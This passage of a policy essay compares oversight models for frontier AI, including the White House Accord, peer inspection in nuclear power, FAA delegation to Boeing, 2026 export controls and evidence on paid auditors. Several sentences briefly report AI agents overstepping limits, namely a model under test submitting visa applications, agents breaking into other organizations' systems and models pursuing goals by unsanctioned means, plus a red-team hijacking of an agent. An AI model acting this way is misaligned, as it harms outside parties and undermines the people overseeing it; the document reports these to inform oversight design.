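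The task force has so far acted mainly as a study group. On October 15 it adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Gold counts the task force's 120 days from that date, which would move the deadline for its own findings to mid-February 2027. The task force has also responded to at least one incident, taking its first "action" after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

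On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place; aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

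These dates make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has an auditor and who it is. The order is awkward, though, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the audits, which each company writes for itself. The Accord also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the board committees could hold their first meetings before they have any outside findings. OpenAI may have already met the December deadline through its November agreements with Apollo Research and three other evaluators.

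### The Frontier Model Forum

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and an organization for this already exists, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to advance safety research, work out best practices and share information with lawmakers, researchers and civil society, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports, including guidance on outside assessments, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another.

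The Forum could greatly improve voluntary review by getting developers to agree on what a competent audit contains. If every audit followed the same outline, readers could see which company had left out a section. But the Forum does not inspect, grade or punish its members, and its membership doesn't match the Accord's. Microsoft, which helped found the Forum, has not signed the Accord, while Nvidia signed the Accord but did not help found the Forum.

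Antitrust law is another obstacle. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the companies' standard-setting meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating to "pace" AI development. A cautious lawyer would probably advise a company to keep any shared standard general and to avoid agreeing on when to delay a model, but specific requirements and rules about delay are the parts of a standard that would matter most in an emergency.

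### Anthropic's draft bill

Congress could give outside evaluation some legal backing without requiring evaluators to be licensed. TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic has circulated a confidential draft of such a bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. Unlike the Accord, the bill would let the government block a model by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

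That test is hard to meet. A model that helps someone design a weapon may pose a serious danger long before that danger is imminent, and the government would need evidence it could present to a judge. Much of that evidence would probably come from evaluators no agency had vetted. A developer could respond with a favorable report from an evaluator it chose, and the judge would have no license or official standard to help decide which evaluator to believe. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order that took effect immediately.

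The draft would also override some state laws, which a voluntary pledge cannot do. If the final version overrode audit requirements such as the one in Illinois, developers could have fewer binding duties than they do now. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

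### How nuclear operators inspect each other

Hürriyet Daily News reported that Elon Musk described the Accord as "grading each other's homework". None of the Accord's four layers requires companies to inspect one another. American nuclear operators, however, have inspected one another for more than 40 years, and their system is the best precedent for effective self-regulation.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities feared that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of the year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because each utility's future depended on how well the others ran their plants.

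About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some are INPO staff, and others are engineers and managers on loan from other utilities. They watch operators at work, look at maintenance and training, and interview staff at all levels. The plant has to respond to their findings with a plan, and the next team checks whether the plant carried it out. The visiting engineers and managers also take home ideas for their own plants.

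INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, so staff can talk about mistakes without seeing them in a newspaper. But chief executives do learn each other's ratings. Rees describes an annual meeting where INPO showed them every plant's rating, and the head of a badly rated plant had to sit among people whose businesses that plant was putting at risk.

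Insurance adds a financial penalty. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers ratings when it sets premiums. Each utility also has a financial stake in the safety of the others' plants, because federal law requires the owners of all the reactors to contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own liability insurance covers. The contribution can exceed $150 million per reactor.

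A public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses every plant, conducts its own inspections and can order a shutdown. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that the company's recovery plan did not address management's failures, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure had not been enough by itself, but it became very effective once the plant was earning nothing and needed the NRC's permission to restart.

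The industry's record improved greatly. Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to one or fewer by 2000. Not all of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC still missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

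### Responsible Care, a program without sanctions

The chemical industry also organized itself after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. Every member had to sign up. But in the early years companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association expelled no company for failing to comply.

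Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 American chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by how poisonous it was. They estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and line of business. This let them check whether members' plants were cleaner than expected, and whether they improved faster than non-members' plants after the program began.

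Companies that joined the program tended to pollute more than others in the same industry, and after it began they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions, a program like this attracts companies that want a good reputation without making the improvements needed to earn it.

The study relied on emissions that plants reported themselves, so a member that began keeping better records could have looked dirtier than it was. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later also found that members' plants polluted more than comparable ones, but in a second study they found that the program had substantially reduced accidents. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the whole industry's reputation at once, while slow pollution mostly goes unnoticed. If so, voluntary programs in AI may do more to prevent public embarrassments,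 such as agents hacking other companies, than to find dangerous abilities that nobody has yet used.

The Accord improves on early Responsible Care by requiring an outside auditor. The chemical association also added outside certification, but only after the years King and Lenox studied. An auditor makes it harder for a company to deceive itself or its board, but does not supply the missing sanction.

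### How much of the nuclear case carries over to AI

Some of the conditions that helped INPO also hold among AI developers. The leading companies are few, and their heads know each other and can meet in one room. The companies also share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems, people demanded new rules for all developers, not just OpenAI.

But the utilities rarely competed. Most had a regional monopoly, so an engineer on loan from another company was no commercial threat. If Google's engineers spent two weeks inside Anthropic, they would see research worth billions of dollars. A developer might also gain from a rival's bad rating, because customers can switch within a day. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill saw a similar difficulty when it recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling, where companies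 guard their technology from one another. Independent auditors avoid these problems, which is a good reason for the Accord to use them instead of peers, but they can't apply the same pressure as a roomful of chief executives.

INPO's inspectors also knew what a well-run plant looked like. INPO's first head had commanded the world's first nuclear submarine, and the navy had spent decades working out how to run reactors safely. AI evaluators have no comparable experience to draw on, and for many tests they disagree about what a good result would mean.

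The financial ties are missing as well. No law makes one developer pay for a rival's catastrophe, and no shared industry insurer bases its premiums on audit results. Developers could change part of this without Congress by founding a mutual insurer that covered only companies with a satisfactory audit. They would then have a reason to care whether their competitors' auditors did good work.

The lack of a regulator is harder to make up for. Since the government improvised by using export controls against Anthropic in June, developers can't be sure it won't intervene again, although Trump has since promised not to restrict AI. By contrast, Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work from published rules, and a plant's managers know what will happen if they break them.

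INPO can keep its ratings secret with little harm to the public because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its own findings. Without a similar regulator for AI, the public has no other source of findings if auditors report only to company boards. Companies that want the public to trust the Accord before any law requires it could publish their auditors' names, the terms of access and a summary of what the auditors found.

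## The case for direct public control

Under direct public control, a government agency sets safety limits for frontier models, tests them or orders tests, and decides whether developers may release them. Private laboratories might run tests for the agency or lend it experts, but officials make the decisions.

Supporters of direct public control begin with the people who bear AI's risks. In October 2026 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Most useful technologies do some harm, so he may be right, but his company earns money from the benefits, while much of the harm could fall on people who never used its models. A private regulator funded by developers has a milder form of the same conflict. A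 government at least has to face both the voters who benefit and those who are harmed. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) would also give workers and civil society groups a say in the decision.

Graham Steele is a former Treasury official and a senior fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He fears that hasty rules could lock in a system that benefits a few established developers and their investors at the public's expense. The institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes the lesson he draws from financial crises, that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework".

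### What finance shows about weak supervision

Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA can enforce the laws Congress passed because it has the support of nearly a century of securities law and an experienced public agency, the SEC. AI has no such body of law or agency. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, which finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's support.

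The 2008 financial crisis tested voluntary oversight more directly. In 2004 the SEC let the largest American investment banks opt in to supervision of their whole business. The banks could also opt out, and the SEC had no clear legal power to supervise their parent companies without consent. In 2008 Bear Stearns collapsed, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and Merrill Lynch sold itself to a rival. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, then closed the program, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work".

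That is good evidence against a scheme like the White House Accord, but it is also a problem for supporters of public control. The SEC's inspector general found that its staff had noticed Bear Stearns's heavy borrowing and large holdings of mortgage securities but had done nothing to limit them. The staff had little formal power over the banks, but they also made poor use of the influence they had.

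Public agencies have done better with other technologies. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, names railroads, drugs and nuclear energy as risky technologies that the United States managed through democratic government. She wants Congress to consider compulsory testing of advanced models, supervisors independent of the companies, and breaking up the largest AI firms. In the meantime, she would have prosecutors use existing laws on negligence, defective products and computer crime.

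The weakness in this record is that regulation came late. The Los Angeles Times reports that Congress created the SEC five years after the crash of 1929. Doctors had identified black lung in coal miners by the mid-19th century, but there were no federal limits on coal dust until 1969. A regulator created after one disaster can still prevent another, but an engineered epidemic might do so much damage that preventing the next one would be little comfort. Supporters therefore need Congress to act unusually early.

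### Two designs for a public authority

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would undergo tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

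Under Amodei's plan, the tester could be a public agency or one of several private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Only the final decision to block has to be made by the government, so the plan could include the licensed verifiers that Clark and Hadfield proposed. Amodei would limit the power to block to his four risks and add protections against political favoritism, though he doesn't specify the protections.

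Amodei wants to keep the list short partly because of his own company's experience. While writing safety rules for its future models, Anthropic found that a rigid list tends to go wrong. Requirements that matter little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its rules in a week, but Congress can't. This is a good argument for a law that names the dangers and leaves the tests to the agency.

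Fortune (2026) reports that when Sacks aimed his "DMV" jibe at Amodei, Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down. Airlines thrive under the FAA, but the agency says it can take five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, and a frontier model is obsolete long before that. An AI agency could have powers like the FAA's but would need to work much faster.

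Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed a more public system. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over the model's code, weights and training data on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million a day, which is the maximum penalty under the FRONTIER Act.

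The department's testers would attack each model as skilled criminals might, and would run some tests in secret. Private assessors could help "to the extent feasible". The program would also look for many dangers beyond Amodei's four, including deception by the model and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labor market. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, justifies the program on the grounds that AI's risks are growing "unchecked and underreported".

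Although the bill is severe, it doesn't require a model to pass any test before release. Even if testers found, and the department reported, that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer could release it as long as it had joined the program and handed over everything officials asked for. The bill is better understood as a first stage, in which the government compels developers to provide evidence. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system, which might include licenses. The Secretary would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including possible nationalization.

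Some of the bill's omissions would cause trouble sooner. It provides no money for the testing, no deadline for finishing a test and no special procedure for appeals. If officials were still examining a model, its developer couldn't be sure whether it had "participated" enough to release the model. The Secretary could propose a new definition of the models the program covers, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution. Like the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, the definition could therefore fall behind as training becomes cheaper.

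LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill after September 29, 2025, when the senators introduced it and it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends.

### Whether governments can hire the testers

The usual objection to such plans is that governments lack the skills. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist who favors a FINRA-style body, concedes in the Washington Examiner that government can build real technical capacity, but notes that developers recruit on market terms. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a Los Angeles Times commentary by an adviser to the nuclear operators' institute, adds that unskilled review can be worse than none and credits the nuclear industry's success to experts the industry itself supplied.

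In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are unsuited both to detecting the risks of frontier models and to judging developers' remedies. Yet to show that the risks are real, he cites tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in which models pursued long-term goals by unsanctioned means.

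Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can build a capable testing team. Britain set up its forerunner in 2023 with £100 million. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and by the end of that year it had tested over 30 frontier models. It advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, far above ordinary civil service pay, and recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A leading laboratory could pay them several times as much, but some researchers evidently accept less money in return for early access to many companies' models and a chance to influence policy.

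The American office, CAISI, has shown similar skill on a much smaller scale. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day.

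CAISI's budget is $15 million, less than a fifth of Britain's. The Institute for Progress recommends $84 million, about the same as Britain spends. Pay is a harder problem, because ordinary federal salaries stop just under $200,000, about a fifth of what Thomas thinks a good AI engineer earns. The government has attracted senior AI experts but has not always kept them. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, and both now work at think tanks.

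Governments also have secret knowledge of weapons that private testers can't buy. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear weapons, to test whether its models reveal dangerous nuclear information. A private evaluator without clearances couldn't tell which answers were dangerous. This supports the senators' choice of department, despite Thomas's objection that it has no regulatory culture.

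Neither institute has shown that it could regulate. Both test unreleased models by agreement with the developer, and no law gives them access. Developers may be open with them partly because an unwelcome finding leads to a fix rather than a ban. If the testers could stop a release, companies might answer their questions through lawyers. Compulsory access would help only if officials knew what to ask for, so a regulator would need skilled staff before it received that power, or at least at the same time.

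### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The manufacturers paid these engineers, but the engineers reported to the FAA. In 2005 the agency created Organization Designation Authorization, under which it now authorizes a unit inside the company, and the company selects and manages the unit's members. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

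The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the work went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency at first gave Boeing's unit 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules, and that the unit had 79 of 91 by November 2016. Congress had pressed the agency for years to delegate more so that American manufacturers could compete.

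The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. It also let the software act on a single sensor. An international panel of aviation regulators later found that Boeing had not fully explained these changes to the FAA, whose specialists therefore never assessed the system as a whole. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS over Indonesia in October 2018 and over Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

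In its final report, published in September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of such employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

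Supporters of public control can fairly cite all this as a warning against letting an industry approve its own products. The warning applies less well to the private bodies that writers on AI propose, because a licensed verifier or a FINRA-style regulator wouldn't employ people whom the developer can promote or dismiss. The closest match in AI to the FAA's arrangement is the White House Accord's internal safety team. But the FAA's staffing matters for every plan in which a small agency supervises a large private body, because its 45 people could not follow the work of 1,500 and learned too little about the change that mattered most.

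Opponents of public control also have a strong point, because companies can capture public agencies too. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a repair, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and after the second crash it grounded the MAX later than most other countries did. The FAA made these decisions itself, and it is a fair example of a public agency that grew too close to a manufacturer. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that capture threatens every regulatory scheme, and that technology companies already shape AI policy through opaque lobbying.

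Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals a manufacturer selects for its unit and assign them advisers from its own staff. Before delegating findings on a critical design feature, the agency must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the law prohibits interfering with employees who act for the FAA.

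The act also created a panel of experts, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reforms had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against these employees. Managers could still affect the employees' pay and their chances of keeping their jobs in a layoff. Rules against pressure evidently protect such employees only partly while the company remains their employer.

### The export controls of June 2026

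Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Three days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter that put Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 under export controls. Another company had claimed it could get around the models' safeguards, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic said officials had given it no specific details of their concern.

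The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments before sending it. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic therefore needed a license to let foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, use the models in any country. It had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented.

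Both advocates and opponents of AI regulation criticized the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

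This was arguably a success for public power. The government stopped a model within days of its release, and the developer strengthened its safeguards. No private body described so far could have acted as forcefully. But officials had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined the order, so outsiders could not tell whether the danger justified it. American customers also lost a product that the order nominally let them keep. Writing in Lawfare, Thomas uses the episode to argue for a self-regulatory organization, since informal negotiation ended the restrictions and neither side seemed happy with that method. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call such action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation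 under a statute or ordinary agency rules.

They object more to the missing procedure than to public power itself, and aviation law shows what a procedure could look like. In an emergency, the FAA can suspend a certificate immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether the emergency is real. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60 days. Anthropic had no comparable process, because the export-control statute exempts these decisions from the usual rules on agency procedure and from most court review. An AI law could let officials act first and still set the same deadlines for review.

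Such a procedure protects a developer only if the reviewers can rule against the administration, which is harder if the president can dismiss them. Khan describes an executive branch that no longer enforces the law against wealthy interests, a Congress distorted by money, and courts hostile to economic regulation. She still thinks handing the job to the companies would be a clear mistake. But an agency built on her advice would work under the same president, Congress and courts, so its powers would need limits that hold even under bad leaders.

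## Who should choose and pay the overseer

Taxes fund public agencies, but a private oversight body has to find its income elsewhere. The companies it oversees usually have the most money and the strongest reason to offer it. In most auditing markets, the audited company also chooses its auditor. This seems to give the auditor an obvious reason to shade its reports, but bias is hard to prove because outsiders seldom know what an honest report would have contained. A few studies have found ways around this problem.

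### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator.

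The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports. But factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

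The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules for two years. Each of these factories had to accept an auditor that the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made surprise visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

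Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), with most just below it. The repeat readings found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

Under the new rules, such false readings fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Some false reporting continued, since particulate readings still clustered below the limit more often than the repeat readings did.

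About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator treated violations. It rarely punished small ones harshly, but factories at more than ten times the limit usually faced a closure warning or lost their electricity, so honest reports gave the dirtiest factories the most reason to change.

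Because all the changes were made together, the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked its work, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work. With checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because factories would still hire them. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do the job if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but the researchers didn't assign it at random.

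The researchers also raised the money for the central fund themselves. The experiment therefore shows what happens when factories stop paying their auditors directly, but not whether an industry would tolerate a levy to replace those payments.

### Copying the experiment in AI

A supervisor could treat AI verifiers in much the same way. It would assign a verifier to each developer, pay the verifier a flat fee from a common fund, and have someone else repeat a random fifth of the verifier's tests on the same saved version of the model. Each assignment should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and a frontier developer is much harder to understand than a dye works.

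Changing the auditor regularly but letting the company choose the next one would achieve far less. Gujarat's three-year limit on using the same auditor did not stop auditors from inventing readings, because a factory that had to change auditors could pick another lenient one.

The small number of AI developers and verifiers would make collusion easier. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment. If AI has only three competent verifiers, each can expect to work with the same developer again soon, and the people who repeat its tests may be former colleagues. Duflo and colleagues worry that even their own checkers might have started colluding with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer. Those checkers came from engineering colleges, which at least had no prospect of auditing the factories themselves. In AI, a university laboratory or a government office such as CAISI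 could repeat the tests.

The accuracy bonus is harder to copy. Auditors and checkers in Gujarat measured the same thing with the same equipment and procedures. A similar bonus would work for a fixed AI test, such as the share of break-in tasks that a model completes. But in open-ended testing, a verifier paid for agreeing with a second tester would lose money by finding a dangerous ability that the second tester had missed. Rewarding discoveries that others can reproduce would make more sense for that work. Neither bonus helps much when a verifier has to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, which is the main task of licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act.

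### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Gujarat's auditors were small firms in a badly policed market, whereas credit rating agencies are large, well-known companies with reputations to protect. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974.

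*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this four-year gap, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the economy can't easily explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

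The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest. S&P's ratings rose only where the potential conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. This is what one would expect if payment influenced the ratings.

But a higher rating may also be a more accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. Issuers' fees may have paid for more analysis, or issuers may have told the agencies more. The two findings are compatible, since an agency could learn more about all its clients while still favoring the most valuable ones.

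Similarly, an AI developer may give better access to a verifier it hires than to one that is funded by donations and comes uninvited, so the hired verifier may produce a better report despite its conflict of interest. This is a reason to give independent verifiers a legal right of access as well as independent funding. A bias of a fifth of a grade matters little on a rating scale with many grades, but if a model must pass a test before release, a similarly small bias could turn a narrow failure into a pass.

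### Whether competition makes it worse

Credit ratings offer some evidence that clients reward a generous overseer. *Do rating agencies benefit* studies a recalibration by Moody's and Fitch that raised their clients' ratings. Afterward, the clients paid less to borrow, and the two agencies earned larger fees and gained market share. This doesn't prove that the agencies recalibrated to win business.

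Ownership can strengthen the temptation. After the financial crisis, Moody's employees testified to Congress that the company's culture changed once it had listed its shares, and that it encouraged staff to focus on revenue and market share at the expense of its reputation. In Gujarat, auditors competed mainly on price. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, which was too little for anyone to have done the work.

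The opposite case is that a verifier known for accuracy might charge more, because its approval is worth more to customers and insurers. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a better reputation could get higher prices. They also think that each firm has more reason to protect its reputation when a market has few firms. But they say recent American history, in which a few large firms dominated auditing and credit rating, suggests that reputation isn't enough without regulation.

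None of these studies compares the same market with more and fewer overseers, so they can't show how many AI overseers there should be. They suggest that competition among overseers is dangerous mainly when the company under review chooses its overseer. This supports the suggestion in California's November report that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers.

### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

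American hospitals provide some evidence on the other side. To treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, a hospital can either pay a private organization to accredit it or have a state agency inspect it. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and Feyman, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that states inspected, using records of more than four million patients.

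Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at state-inspected ones. The difference did not meet the study's preset threshold for statistical significance. Death rates after surgery were the same. Medical patients at accredited hospitals were readmitted slightly less often (22.4% compared with 23.2%), but patients rated state-inspected hospitals slightly higher.

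In the study by Lam and colleagues, accredited hospitals did no worse than state-inspected ones, as one might expect them to if paying the inspector ruined the inspection. But the hospitals had chosen their own form of review. Ashish Jha, who worked on the study, told reporters that large, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have accreditation from the Joint Commission, the biggest accreditor, according to Advisory Board (2018). Such hospitals might have had better results under any inspector, which could hide weaknesses in private accreditation. Another possible explanation, given in a federal patient-safety service's summary of the study, is that private and state inspections have become similar.

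Supporters of accreditation dispute the choice of measure. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, argues that researchers should look at the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. A wider review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found benefits, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. However, several of these studies compared hospitals that met the accreditors' standards well with hospitals that met them badly. Such comparisons are evidence that the standards are good, but they don't show that hospitals should choose who applies them.

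The hospital studies are the least useful part of this evidence for AI oversight. Nobody repeated the inspections to check whether the original findings were truthful. The comparison also works only because hospitals treat millions of patients and count the deaths, and AI catastrophes are too rare to compare in this way.

### A certifier that never examined the product

In the European Union, makers of riskier medical devices must get approval from a "notified body", usually a private company that they hire. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. Around 2000, PIP began filling some of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. It kept the purchases out of its business records and falsified invoices.

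Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that TÜV carried out eight assessments at PIP's factory between 1998 and 2008 and approved the company every time. PIP knew about each visit in advance. TÜV never physically inspected an implant or audited the business records. The fraud came to light in 2010, after the French public agency received information about possible problems. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

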